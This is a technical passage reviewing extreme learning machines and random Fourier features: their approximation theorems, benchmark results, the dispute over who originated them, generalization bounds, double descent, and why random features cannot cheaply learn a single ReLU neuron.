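Some of the other objections from Perfilieva and colleagues are weaker. They note that two units might receive identical weights, which would make two columns of H equal, but this has probability zero and the theorem allows for it. Their main example is a set of 400 points on an interval of length about π, with neighbouring targets that swing between positive and negative. A network with 400 sigmoid units came nowhere near fitting them and gave outputs close to zero, which they count as a refutation. By the determinant argument, though, the exact matrix is invertible with probability one, so the failure has to come from rounding. If the weights lie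 between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree 30 or so matches each sigmoid feature on this interval to about 16 digits, the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The 400 columns therefore have a numerical rank of only about 30. This is a worse problem for users than the missing condition, because it affects the sigmoid too. A network with 8,000 ReLU units did fit the same points.

Perfilieva and colleagues also prove a replacement theorem. It requires the input vectors to be linearly independent, so it covers at most as many examples as there are input coordinates. If the data have only one input coordinate, it covers only one example.

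Wang, Cao and Yuan (2014), in *A Study on Effectiveness of Extreme Learning Machine*, avoid a rank-deficient hidden-layer output matrix H by choosing the hidden units deterministically instead of at random. They project the inputs onto a line, in a direction that gives each input a different value, and centre a Gaussian bump on each of the first D examples. The bumps are so narrow that each one is almost zero at the other examples. In the part of H for those D examples, each diagonal entry is then larger than the rest of its row combined, which guarantees full rank. The ridge penalty solves the same numerical problem more simply and keeps the random layer.

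### Universal approximation and its price

For noisy data, it matters more whether random units can approximate any continuous function, given enough of them, than whether they can fit n points exactly. Huang's theorem applies to any activation function that is piecewise continuous and not constant. If networks with tuned hidden units can approximate every continuous function, then networks with random hidden units can too, with probability one, as D goes to infinity. The random units may come from any continuous distribution.

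The distribution of random weights and biases must include the units needed to approximate the target function. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, and the biases are uniform between 2 and 3, then the input to each ReLU, wx + b, is at least 1. Every ReLU therefore stays active and every feature is a linear function of x, so no number of these units can closely approximate |x|.

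The theorem also doesn't specify how many units are needed. In 1995, Boris Igelnik and Pao gave a theorem in which the mean squared error shrinks like 1/D. Needell, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Random Vector Functional Link Networks for Function Approximation on Manifolds*, called this theorem "correct in spirit" but found several flaws in its proof, which they repaired. Despite the title, the networks in their theorems have no direct links, so the result also holds for extreme learning machines.

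The proof uses the random layer to estimate an integral. It first blurs the target function f with narrow bumps built from the activation function; the narrower the bumps, the closer the result is to f. It then rewrites the blurred function as an integral over all possible hidden units, which amounts to an infinitely wide network whose readout weights have an explicit formula. Averaging the contributions of D randomly drawn units estimates this integral, with a mean squared error equal to the variance of a single unit's contribution divided by D.

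In this construction, each coordinate of the weight vector w is drawn independently and uniformly from −αΩ to αΩ, where α and Ω depend on f and the desired accuracy. Each bias is −w · y − αu, where y is a random point in the region containing the data and u is another random number. This ties the unit's position to that region, unlike the biases in the ReLU example above. The activation function or its derivative must have a finite total area under its curve, a condition that the sigmoid meets and the ReLU does not.

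Needell and colleagues also corrected the theorem's convergence claim. For a fixed box, the error falls at the rate 1/D towards a small positive level rather than zero. For the error to reach zero, the box has to grow with D, and then no rate is guaranteed.

The main obstacle is the constant in front of 1/D. The formula for a unit's readout weight contains the product of all d of its input weights, so the largest terms in the average grow like Ω to the power d. With ten inputs, doubling Ω makes them about a thousand times larger. In the finite-width version of the theorem, the required D is proportional to (1/ε) log(1/(ηε)) times a factor that grows exponentially with d, where ε is the permitted squared error and η is the permitted probability of failure. If the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension m, Needell and colleagues can replace d by m in that factor. Their construction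 then combines several networks, each working in the local coordinates of one patch of the surface, which requires knowing the surface in advance.

### The 2006 benchmarks

Huang, Zhu and Siew compared their method with a network trained by backpropagation and with support vector machines, on a 1.9 GHz Pentium 4. A support vector machine uses a kernel to compare each new input with some of the training examples, its support vectors. These are three of the tests:

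| Task | Method | Units or support vectors | Training time | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sinc | random layer | 20 | 0.125 s | error 0.0097 |
| | backpropagation | 20 | 21.26 s | error 0.0159 |
| | support vectors | about 2,500 | 1,273 s | error 0.0130 |
| Satellite images | random layer | 500 | 14.9 s | 89.04% correct |
| | backpropagation | 100 | 12,561 s | 82.34% correct |
| Forest cover | random layer | 200 | 1.6 min | 90.21% correct |
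| | trained network, from another paper | 100 | 12 min | 81.85% correct |
| | support vectors | 31,806 | 694 min | 89.90% correct |

In the sinc test, the networks learned the function sin(x)/x from 5,000 points with uniform noise of up to ±0.2 on the targets, and were tested on points without noise. The training noise had a root-mean-square size of 0.115, and the random layer's training error was 0.1148, about as low as the noise allowed. Backpropagation had a higher training error, 0.1196 on average. A trained network with 20 units could have matched the random network's error by using the same weights, so backpropagation must have stopped well short of the best fit. The difference in error therefore reflects the optimizer more than the value of training the hidden weights.

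On the satellite images, the baseline overfit instead. It classified 95.26% of the training examples correctly, compared with 93.52% for the random layer, but its accuracy was 13 points lower on the test set. Huang, Zhu and Siew mention early stopping, a standard guard against overfitting, only for their regression tests. Because backpropagation took so long, they ran this baseline only five times, compared with fifty for the random layer.

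Backpropagation took so long largely because it used Levenberg–Marquardt, which solves a system of equations with one unknown per weight at every step. MATLAB's documentation recommended this method for networks with up to several hundred weights, and the satellite network had 3,600 input weights alone. Plain gradient steps would have been a fairer comparison at that size. The paper also reports exactly the same backpropagation time, 6,132.2 seconds, for a dataset with 43,500 examples and another with 5,200, which looks like a copying error. It puts the largest speed-up on this group of datasets at 4,200 times, but the largest ratio in its table is about 3,400.

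The forest cover task was to separate one type of forest from six others, with 100,000 training examples and 481,012 test examples. Backpropagation ran out of memory, so the figure for a trained network came from an earlier paper by other researchers. The support vector machine ran only once, and its accuracy was within a third of a percentage point of the random layer's. The random layer took 1.6 minutes and the support vector machine took more than 11 hours, a difference too large to be explained by software.

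The results on the 13 smaller regression datasets were less impressive. The random layer had a lower test error than backpropagation on all 13, usually by a little, but a higher error than support vector regression on eight. It trained 4 times faster than backpropagation on one dataset and over 200 times faster on another. The networks trained with backpropagation made predictions faster because they needed fewer units, 5 rather than 125 in the most extreme case.

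Later comparisons support the least-squares readout more than the random hidden units. In a 2012 paper, Huang and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on 36 kinds of dataset. They reported results similar to those of support vector machines on regression and two-class problems, and much better results on problems with more classes. They also reported that earlier versions did badly on sparse data. In 2014, Manuel Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, who published their own classifier based on kernel extreme learning machines that year, compared 179 classifiers on 121 datasets in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* Random forests performed best, and an extreme learning machine with a Gaussian kernel was in the leading group. But the kernel version, which the 2012 paper introduced, is ridge regression with a kernel and has no random layer,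 so its strong performance is not evidence for random hidden units.

The 2012 paper also argues that support vector machines reach "suboptimal" solutions, because the constant in their output adds a constraint to the equivalent problem that the software solves. This is backwards, since the constant is an extra adjustable number in the original problem, and including it can't make the best achievable value worse.

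### The dispute over the name

Wang and Wan, who worked in the same school at Nanyang as Guang-Bin Huang, wrote in 2008 that the name "extreme learning machine" was unnecessary. Broomhead and Lowe had already fixed their hidden units and solved for the readout, and Pao's networks differed from the extreme learning machine only in their direct links. Igelnik and Pao had also published an approximation theorem.

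Huang replies in the same issue that Lowe chose only the centres at random and set a single width, shared by all units, by hand. If that width were random too, the network could no longer approximate every function. Broomhead and Lowe also studied interpolation of given points, not universal approximation. In his 2015 article, Huang adds that Igelnik and Pao's proof covers only "semi-random" units, whose biases depend on their weights and the data. However, in the repaired proof the biases depend on the weights and on random points of the region, not on the training examples.

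One of his distinctions matters in practice for autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input. With direct links from input to output, the readout can copy the input, set all the weights on the hidden units to zero and learn nothing. An extreme learning machine can't do this because it has no direct links.

The paper by Schmidt and his co-authors is harder for Huang to answer. He writes that he didn't know of it until 2012 and cited it from then on. He calls the constant a₀ a real difference, but one extra hidden unit with zero input weights would have the same effect. The algorithm was not new in 2006. Huang's claim to have proved more about it is better founded, though the proofs had gaps. He also argues more broadly that if every relative of an old idea had to keep the old name, all of these networks would be called perceptrons. The meaning of "extreme" has also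 changed, from speed, ease of use and small errors in 2006 to going beyond conventional techniques towards learning like the brain's by 2015.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, criticized the method in a Facebook post, which a blog copied as *Yann LeCun's Comments on Extreme Learning Machine (ELM)* (2015). He wrote that an extreme learning machine is exactly a Gamba perceptron, and that connecting the first layer randomly is "just about the stupidest thing you could do". He said people had spent almost sixty years finding better ways to expand an input, such as polynomials, kernels centred on the training examples, clustering and backpropagation. He accepted that random weights could work for simple functions with few labelled examples, but asked why anyone would not use a support vector machine in that case. He also predicted that such networks would never beat records on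 complex tasks like speech recognition or ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. He has been right about ImageNet, where networks with trained filters hold the records. Huang replied by citing his own 2015 article, which covers theory and precedence but reports no results on either task.

In the 2006 timings, a fixed set of 200 units took much less time to fit and run than a kernel machine with 31,806 support vectors, which answers LeCun's question about support vector machines.

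### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Engineers still choose extreme learning machines mainly because they are quick to fit. *Modelling non-linear aeroelastic loads in long-span bridges with extreme learning machines* (2026) applies them to the forces that wind exerts on a moving bridge, and cites as their advantage over iterative training that least squares takes little computation. *Evolutionary Extreme Learning Machine of ab-initio Energy Landscapes for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) uses them to predict the energies of candidate crystal structures.

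Extreme learning machines have also been adapted for small hardware. *Integer-Only Operations on Extreme Learning Machine Test Time Classification* (2026) describes running a trained classifier with only integer arithmetic. It also repeats Theorem 2.1 without any extra condition and wrongly lists the ReLU as infinitely differentiable, although the function has a kink at zero. *Online Learning Extreme Learning Machine with Low-Complexity Predictive Plasticity Rule* (2025) describes a version without the least-squares step, for a reprogrammable chip that must learn while it runs. After an error, the chip adds a small multiple of the hidden features to one output unit's weights or subtracts it from another's. This is almost the same as the Mark I's error-correction rule.

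Some recent work replaces the computed random layer with a physical one. In *Over-The-Air Extreme Learning Machines with Nonlinear Stacked Intelligent Metasurfaces* (2026), a radio link serves as the hidden layer. The transmitter sends the input as a signal, the wireless channel mixes it with random coefficients, and a surface in front of the receiver's antennas applies the nonlinearity. Training sets only the weights the receiver uses to combine its antenna signals, using the ridge regression formula. *XL MIMO Extreme Learning Machines* (2026) applies the same idea to very large antenna arrays, and *Photonic Extreme Learning Machines using Event-Based detection* (2026) implements the layer optically.

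A fixed layer suits such hardware because nobody has to adjust it or even model it. Least squares needs only the recorded features, whereas backpropagation requires knowing how each internal setting affects the output. *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems* (2026) treats the device as a black box. The device receives an input and settles into a steady state, and training fits only a linear readout of K measurements of that state.

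## Random Fourier features and kernel machines

In theory, extreme learning machines can draw their hidden units from any continuous distribution, but the theorems provide little basis for choosing one. In 2007, Ali Rahimi of Intel Research and Benjamin Recht of Caltech arrived at nearly the same model while trying to speed up kernel machines. In their version, the distribution of the random weights determines which inputs the model treats as similar.

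### Kernels and the n-by-n matrix

A kernel K(x, z) measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, h(x) · h(z). The most common is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as their distance grows beyond the bandwidth σ. Its exact feature vectors are infinitely long, so no program can compute them directly.

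Ridge regression can do without them. The readout formula a = (HᵀH + kI)⁻¹Hᵀy also equals Hᵀ(HHᵀ + kI)⁻¹y, and every entry of HHᵀ is an inner product of two feature vectors, which the kernel supplies. Let G be the n × n matrix of kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ). The prediction for a new input x is then

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x), with c = (G + kI)⁻¹y.

This is kernel ridge regression. Support vector machines use the same trick with a different loss.

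The drawback is the matrix G, which for a million examples has 10¹² entries and takes up 8 terabytes. Solving for c takes about n³ = 10¹⁸ operations, or more than 11 days on a processor that sustains 10¹² operations a second. Each prediction then compares the new input with up to a million stored examples.

### From a kernel to random cosines

Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the infinite feature vector with a short random one. Their method covers kernels that depend only on the difference x − z, and it starts from a theorem of the mathematician Salomon Bochner. A continuous function of x − z is a valid kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. If the kernel equals 1 at x = z, that measure is a probability distribution p(w), and for a real-valued kernel

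K(x − z) = the average of cos(w · (x − z)) over vectors w drawn from p.

A computer can estimate an average by sampling. The remaining step is to split the cosine into a product of one number computed from x and another computed from z. For this, let b be a random shift, uniform between 0 and 2π, and use the identity

2 cos(w · x + b) cos(w · z + b) = cos(w · (x − z)) + cos(w · (x + z) + 2b).

For any w, the last term averages to zero over b, because it runs through complete periods of the cosine. The other term averages to K(x − z). Each random pair (w, b) therefore gives an estimate that is right on average, and D pairs give the mean of D such estimates. Putting the scaling into the features gives

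hⱼ(x) = √(2/D) cos(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

and h(x) · h(z) is approximately K(x − z). These are random Fourier features. The result is a random feature model with a cosine activation, and the readout is the ridge solution from before. The choice of kernel survives only in the distribution of the weights:

| Kernel, with Δ = x − z | Distribution of each coordinate of w |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, exp(−‖Δ‖²/2σ²) | Gaussian with standard deviation 1/σ |
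| Laplacian, exp(−Σ\|Δᵢ\|) | Cauchy, with density 1/(π(1 + w²)) |
| Cauchy, the product of 1/(1 + Δᵢ²) | Laplace, with density ½exp(−\|w\|) |

A narrow Gaussian kernel needs high frequencies, because only fast-changing features can tell nearby points apart.

The same paper also presents random binning, which lays a randomly shifted grid with a random cell size over the input space and gives each input a feature vector indicating which cell it falls in. If the cell sizes are drawn from a suitable distribution, the probability that two inputs share a cell equals their Laplacian kernel value, so averaging over many grids approximates the kernel.

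### How many features a chosen error takes

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, worked out the variance of the estimate exactly. For the shifted cosines it is

(1/D) × (1 + ½K(2Δ) − K(Δ)²).

With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the variance of the kernel estimate from D random features is 0.5/D for identical inputs, 0.7/D for inputs a distance σ apart and almost 1/D for distant ones. The typical error is therefore at most 1/√D, which is 0.05 with 400 features and 0.01 with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many features.

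Another version drops the shift b and uses two features for each w, the sine and the cosine of w · x. For a Gaussian kernel and the same total number of features, its variance is (1 − K(Δ)²)²/D, which is always lower than with the shifted version and is zero for identical inputs. Sutherland and Schneider noted that three machine learning libraries used the shifted version at the time.

Some pairs of inputs have errors larger than the typical one. When the features are sine and cosine pairs, Rahimi and Recht's bound on the probability of an error of at least ε is 2 exp(−Dε²/4), where D is the total number of features. By this bound, about 8,500 features are enough to keep the error for one pair of inputs below 0.05 with 99% probability, and about 37,000 are enough to do so for every pair among 10,000 training examples at once.

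The method is then useless, because solving with the exact 10,000 × 10,000 matrix would take less computation. The survey by Liu and colleagues collects sharper theorems of this kind and similarly concludes that guarantees for the whole kernel matrix need a number of features proportional to n. Random Fourier features can save work only if good predictions don't require an accurate kernel matrix, and the first experiments suggested that they often don't.

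### The 2007 experiments

Rahimi and Recht fitted the readout by ridge regression and compared it with support vector machines. The errors below are percentages of wrong answers for classification, and root-mean-square errors relative to the size of the targets for regression.

| Task | Training examples | D | Random Fourier features | Exact support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (regression) | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6%, 20 s | 11%, 31 s |
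| Census (regression) | 18,000 | 500 | 5%, 36 s | 9%, 13 min |
| Adult (classification) | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9%, 9 s | 15.1%, 7 min |
| Forest Cover (classification) | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6%, 71 min | 2.2%, 44 h |

An approximation rarely beats the exact method by a factor of three, so the CPU result must be partly due to differences in loss function and settings. Adult is the cleaner comparison, with almost equal errors and a large reduction in time. A fifth dataset, of 4.9 million network connections, is a weak test of the method because Rahimi and Recht found that 50 random training examples were enough to reach an error of about 8%.

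On Forest Cover, random Fourier features made five times as many errors as the exact kernel machine, while random binning with 50 grids matched the exact machine's 2.2% error in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht explain that memorizing local detail helps on this task, and that a grid preserves this detail better than a few thousand smooth Fourier features, which blur it. The exact machine's result also weakens the 2006 benchmark's evidence for extreme learning machines. In that benchmark, the random layer matched a support vector machine that had about 10% error on Forest Cover, with about a fifth as many training examples as the exact machine.

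The 2007 paper won the Test of Time award at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2017.

### Random kitchen sinks

A year later, Rahimi and Recht chose random features without starting from a kernel. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, a feature can be any bounded function φ(x; w) of the input, with parameters w drawn from any distribution p, and there is no need to know which kernel the features approximate. For example, the yes/no rules they tested against AdaBoost only check whether one randomly chosen input coordinate is above a random threshold.

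The cost of sampling at random lies in the constant in front of the paper's 1/√n + 1/√D error bound. Suppose the target function is an infinitely wide network, f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw. If the generator draws D units from p, giving each unit the readout weight α(w)/(D p(w)) makes the sum equal f on average. Units that matter a lot but seldom come up need huge weights, and these make the sum erratic. Let C be the largest value of |α(w)|/p(w). With probability at least 1 − δ, some readout then has a root-mean-square error of at most

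(C/√D) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

For δ = 0.01 and an error of 0.1, this takes about 1,600 × C² features.

C can be large even when the generator seems well chosen. If the features are cosines with standard Gaussian frequencies and the target is the wide bump exp(−‖x‖²/8), whose frequencies are Gaussian with half that standard deviation, then C is 2 to the power d. This happens because the target's frequencies are concentrated in a region that the generator samples less and less often as the dimension d grows. With ten inputs, the bound requires about a million times as many features as it would if C were 1. For the narrow bump exp(−2‖x‖²), which needs higher frequencies than the generator usually produces, C is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

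Methods that choose each unit using the data also have errors that shrink like 1/√D, but with a smaller constant and for a larger class of functions. They need only the total weight ∫|α(w)| dw to be finite, however it is distributed over w.

### About √n log n features are enough

Under the 2008 bound, D has to grow in proportion to n for the second term to match the first. Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved that about √n log n features are enough for ridge regression. With that many, the gap in expected error between the fitted model and the best function available to the kernel shrinks like 1/√n, the best possible worst-case rate for exact kernel ridge regression.

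The theorem has several conditions:

- The loss is squared error, and the features are bounded and continuous.
- The targets are bounded, or at least have light-tailed noise.
- A best function exists within the kernel's own function space, which consists of the functions the kernel can represent with finite weights.
- The number of examples is above some minimum, and the penalty k is about √n.

So few features suffice because of the ridge penalty. Any function can be split into components ordered by the kernel's eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Ridge regression multiplies component i by μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ), where λ = k/n, so it keeps components whose eigenvalues are well above λ and nearly erases those whose eigenvalues are well below it. The sum of these factors, the effective dimension, measures how many components the fit uses. For a kernel with K(x, x) = 1 the eigenvalues add up to 1, so the effective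 dimension is at most 1/λ, which is √n for this penalty. The random features have to reproduce only the components that the fit uses, and the logarithmic factor allows for an unlucky random draw. Errors elsewhere in the kernel matrix do little harm because the penalty suppresses the other components anyway.

For a million examples, √n log n is about 14,000, ignoring the constant. Forming HᵀH then takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a little over three minutes on the processor that needed 11 days for the exact kernel.

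The theorem compares worst-case performance, so random features can still do worse than the exact kernel on a particular dataset. On a task full of local detail, an exact kernel with a smaller penalty can do much better than its worst case, but a smaller penalty keeps more components, which need more random features. On Forest Cover, √n log n is about 9,500, roughly twice the number of features Rahimi and Recht used, but doubling their features probably would not have closed the fivefold gap.

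Rudi and Rosasco's second theorem covers such easier problems, where the error of exact kernel ridge regression falls faster than 1/√n. The number of features needed depends on how smooth the target is and how quickly the eigenvalues fall. For a smooth target and fast-falling eigenvalues, √n features give an error of order 1/n. If the target only just belongs to the kernel's function space, the same error takes about n features, so the random layer offers no savings. In their simulation with up to 10,000 examples, the number of features needed to come within 5% of the exact kernel's error matched the theory to within one standard deviation.

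Drawing features in proportion to their usefulness for the data, measured by their leverage scores, can lower these counts, in the best case to a constant. But the leverage scores must be estimated, and the theorem's construction relies on the true distribution of the data, which is unknown in practice. The Nyström method, which chooses centres among the training inputs, needs about as many units in the worst case and fewer in easier cases.

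Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly widened the conditions and left the count alone:

- *Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (2025) extends the √n log n result from ridge regression to a whole family of fitting methods and to targets of any smoothness within the theory's range. It leaves open how many features the hardest problems need, those with rough targets and quickly falling eigenvalues.
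- Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, covers targets outside the kernel's function space and noise with occasional extreme values. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of features stays the same, but extreme noise raises the minimum number of examples. Part of the hard range remains out of reach unless the kernel meets an extra condition.
- *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (2025) treats models that also learn their activation functions. For an excess error of ε, plain sampling needs about 1/ε features, up to a logarithm. Since n has to grow like 1/ε², this is √n again.

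A more practical approach is to draw more features than needed and discard the useless ones, as *Random Feature Pruning for Multi-Class Classification* (2026) proposes. This saves memory and prediction time, but the program still has to generate the discarded features.

### The error peak at D = n

These theorems assume a sensible penalty, without which adding features can make predictions worse. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived an exact formula for the test error when the inputs are uniform on a sphere and D, n and the input dimension d all grow in fixed proportion. With almost no penalty, the test error first falls as D grows, then climbs to a sharp peak where D equals n. Past the peak it falls again, often below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent.

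When the number of features D equals the number of training examples n, the feature matrix H is square, and exactly one readout fits all the examples. Some singular values of H, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, are close to zero. Without a penalty, fitting divides the matching part of the targets by each singular value, so a value of 0.001 multiplies that part by 1,000. The readout weights become very large, and the predictions swing widely between training points. If D is much larger than n, many readouts fit perfectly, and the solver returns the one with the smallest weights.

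The ridge penalty replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + k). With k = 0.01, the factor for s = 0.001 drops from 1,000 to about 0.1. In Mei and Montanari's formula, the peak shrinks as the penalty grows and disappears with the best penalty for each D, so the error keeps falling as D increases.

Mei and Montanari found the peak even for a linear target without noise. In ordinary linear regression, the peak comes entirely from fitting noise, but random features also distort the target itself when D is close to n.

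They also found that the best penalty depends on the noise. With noisy data, a positive penalty gives the lowest error, but if the signal is strong enough, the best model is extremely wide and needs practically no penalty. In that case, the nonlinear part of the activation adds a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of HHᵀ, as a penalty would.

In this setting the error is always lowest in the limit of infinite D. This is consistent with Rudi and Rosasco's result, which shows how few features are enough to preserve the rate at which the error falls with n, ignoring constant factors. Mei and Montanari's formula includes those factors. A model with √n log n features can therefore have the right rate and still be less accurate than a wider one.

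### Speech recognition against deep networks

May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, tested random Fourier features against deep networks on much larger problems. The models had to assign each 25-millisecond slice of sound to one of up to 5,000 speech states, and a separate system turned these guesses into text. The kernel models had 100,000 random features, or 200,000 for TIMIT, a set of read English sentences. The deep networks had four fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 to 4,000 units. The final test errors were:

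| Dataset | Training slices | Deep network | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali phone calls (words wrong) | 7.7 million | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Broadcast News (words wrong) | 16 million | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Cantonese phone calls (characters wrong) | 7.5 million | 63.7% | 63.2% |
| TIMIT (speech sounds wrong) | 2.3 million | 20.5% | 20.4% |

The two approaches perform equally well on these figures, but May and colleagues used training to select random features for the task. They drew features in 50 rounds, each time keeping those with the largest trained readout weights. They also split the readout into two trained matrices with a narrow layer between them, a linear bottleneck. On Broadcast News, 100,000 features and 5,000 states would otherwise have needed 500 million readout weights, too many for their graphics cards. Training the two matrices together is no longer a convex problem.

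Without feature selection, the bottleneck or a better rule for slowing and stopping training, the best random feature models trailed the best plain networks on the development data by 1.5 percentage points on Bengali, 0.9 on Cantonese and 1.2 on TIMIT. The bottleneck and the better rule also helped the networks, but by less. The comparison therefore supports wide, shallow models with a partly trained feature layer more than purely random ones. It leaves out networks with recurrent or attention layers, which later speech recognizers rely on.

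### A random layer approximates a fixed kernel

As D grows, the inner products of the random features converge to K, and the fitted model approaches kernel ridge regression with K. Once the model is close to that limit, adding features cannot help. A wide random layer will do well if the kernel suits the task. Otherwise, the layer needs a different kernel, which requires a different activation function or weight distribution.

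Suppose only one of an image's 784 pixels determines its label, and the others vary at random by similar amounts. The Gaussian kernel depends on the distance between two images, and the important pixel contributes only about 0.13% of the squared distance on average, so two images with opposite labels are almost as similar under the kernel as two with the same label. A trained first layer can put all its weight on the important pixel, but a random one spreads its weight over all 784.

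In their speech experiments, May and colleagues also tried a sparse Gaussian kernel, in which each random unit receives only five randomly chosen inputs out of 360 or more. It performed best in most of their settings. The units were still random, but restricting their inputs changed the kernel to one that suited the data better.

Mei and Montanari cite a result that shows how much a poor match can limit learning. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a random feature model with many more than d but far fewer than d² features can learn only the linear part of the target, however many examples it has. The same limit applies when the number of examples is in that range, however many features the model has. For d = 784, d² is about 615,000, so learning quadratic patterns would take hundreds of thousands of both features and examples, and learning cubic patterns would take hundreds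 of millions. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and data with simpler structure can require far fewer of both.

Very wide networks can also behave like a fixed kernel when every layer is trained, if they start from suitable random weights and those weights barely change. Training improves on a fixed kernel only when it changes the features substantially. For some target functions, even one as simple as a single neuron, learning the features lets a network fit the target with exponentially fewer units.

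## Learning a single neuron: what random features cannot do cheaply

The simplest target that separates fixed features from trained ones is a network with one hidden unit,

y = max(0, w* · x + b*),

whose d inputs are independent standard Gaussians. One trained unit can represent it exactly. A random feature model has to assemble it from D units whose weights don't depend on w*.

Random features are inefficient even without the ReLU. Suppose the target is w* · x, with w* of length 1, and the features are wⱼ · x for D random directions wⱼ in d dimensions. The readout can only produce directions in the span of the wⱼ. When D ≤ d, this span is a random D-dimensional subspace that captures on average a share D/d of the squared length of w*. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that with D ≤ d/2 every readout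 has a mean squared error of at least 1/4, except with exponentially small probability. With D = d the fit is exact, so the random layer needs about d units to match one linear neuron. For a ReLU neuron, the number of units needed can be exponential in d.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem allows any features of the form fⱼ(Wx), where the rows of W are uniformly random unit vectors. The fⱼ can be deep networks, as long as no feature has a root-mean-square size above exp(c₂d). For every d above some constant, there is a bias b*, of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, such that the following holds for every w* of length d³. With probability above 1 − exp(−c₃d) over the draw of W, any readout a with

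E[(Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ(Wx) − max(0, w* · x + b*))²] ≤ 1/50

must have

D × maxⱼ|aⱼ| ≥ exp(c₃d)/(200d⁴).

Here c₂ and c₃ are positive absolute constants. Either the number of features or the largest readout weight must grow exponentially with d, and gradient methods generally can't train such models efficiently. The proof actually gives a probability of 1 − D exp(−c₃d), so the guarantee weakens once D is exponentially large in d.

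The proof builds a zigzag wave out of ReLU units:

1. Adding up about 6d² copies of one ReLU unit with different biases, each with a coefficient of at most 2, gives a triangle wave ψ(w · x) that runs up and down between −1 and 1 with period 4. If w has length d, then w · x has a standard deviation of d, so for d = 100 one standard deviation covers 25 periods.
2. Any fixed function f is almost uncorrelated with such a wave in a random direction. Averaged over directions, the squared correlation is at most 20‖f‖² exp(−cd). Roughly, a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions nearly at right angles to one another, the waves along them are nearly uncorrelated, and f has only its own squared size to share among them all.
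3. A readout with moderate weights is therefore also nearly uncorrelated with the wave, and its mean squared error on the wave is close to the wave's own mean square, which is at least 1/6.
4. If the features could fit every one of the 6d² shifted units closely, adding up the fits would fit the wave, which step 3 rules out. So at least one bias gives a unit that the features cannot fit.
5. The random rows of W favour no direction, so a bias that is hard for one w* is hard for all others of the same length. Multiplying the unit by d² then turns length d into length d³.

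In step 4, if each fit has a root-mean-square error of 1/(50d²), the sum is off by at most about 0.24, while the wave has a root-mean-square size of at least 0.41. This works if 1/50 bounds the root-mean-square error rather than its square, so the theorem's threshold should strictly be 1/2,500, which changes only the constant.

The theorem's accuracy requirement is a more serious limitation. For d = 100, w* has length one million, so w* · x has a standard deviation of one million, while a mean squared error of 1/50 means a typical error of 0.14. The bound therefore shows that random features need many units to be accurate to about one part in seven million. They can reach a rough fit with far fewer. Yehudai and Shamir show that a shorter w* gives a similar bound, but the permitted error shrinks correspondingly.

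A second theorem covers features of any kind drawn from any fixed distribution, including kernel functions K(xᵢ, x) centred on the training inputs. It proves only that some w* of length d³ is hard, whereas the first theorem proves this for every w* of that length. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the readout weights is unnecessary. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) strengthened the lower bound and resolved an open question from Yehudai and Shamir's paper.

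Gradient descent does learn this kind of target, at least on Gaussian inputs, where earlier proofs cited by Yehudai and Shamir show that a single trained ReLU unit finds the target unit. Most of these proofs leave out the bias, but Yehudai and Shamir don't think including it is a real obstacle. They wanted to test a popular explanation of deep learning, in which very wide networks train well because their hidden weights barely move. That explanation covers only what random features could also learn, so it can't explain how a network learns even a single neuron.

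Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, trained a neural network and a random feature model, each with 1,500 units, by gradient descent on 10,000 examples of a single-neuron target. The network's error fell roughly like 1/t² in training time t, at much the same rate in every dimension. The random feature model's error fell much more slowly in high dimensions. Training and test errors stayed close, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap.

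### Few random directions come close to the target

In high dimensions, a random unit almost never points close to a given target direction. If w* is the target and w is a random direction in d dimensions, the probability that the cosine of the angle between them is at least t is at most exp(−dt²/2). The typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. For d = 100 this is 0.1, and the probability that w is within 60 degrees of w* (t = 0.5) is at most exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. A layer would need at least about 270,000 units to expect one that close. In three dimensions, a quarter of all directions are within 60 degrees of the target, but for d = 784 the bound on that fraction is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

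A proof must also account for combinations of units, because the readout can combine many that are each poorly aligned with w*. In the linear example with d = 100, 100 random directions reproduce any w* exactly, although the best of them typically has a cosine of only about 0.25 with w*. The triangle-wave argument works because it covers every combination with moderate weights.

The geometry still suggests why the readout weights have to be large. Wojtowytsch and E explain that the readout must concentrate its weight on units near the neuron's direction to represent that neuron. These are the important but rare units that need huge weights in Rahimi and Recht's bound, and they become rarer as the dimension grows.

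### Barron's comparison of fixed and adjustable units

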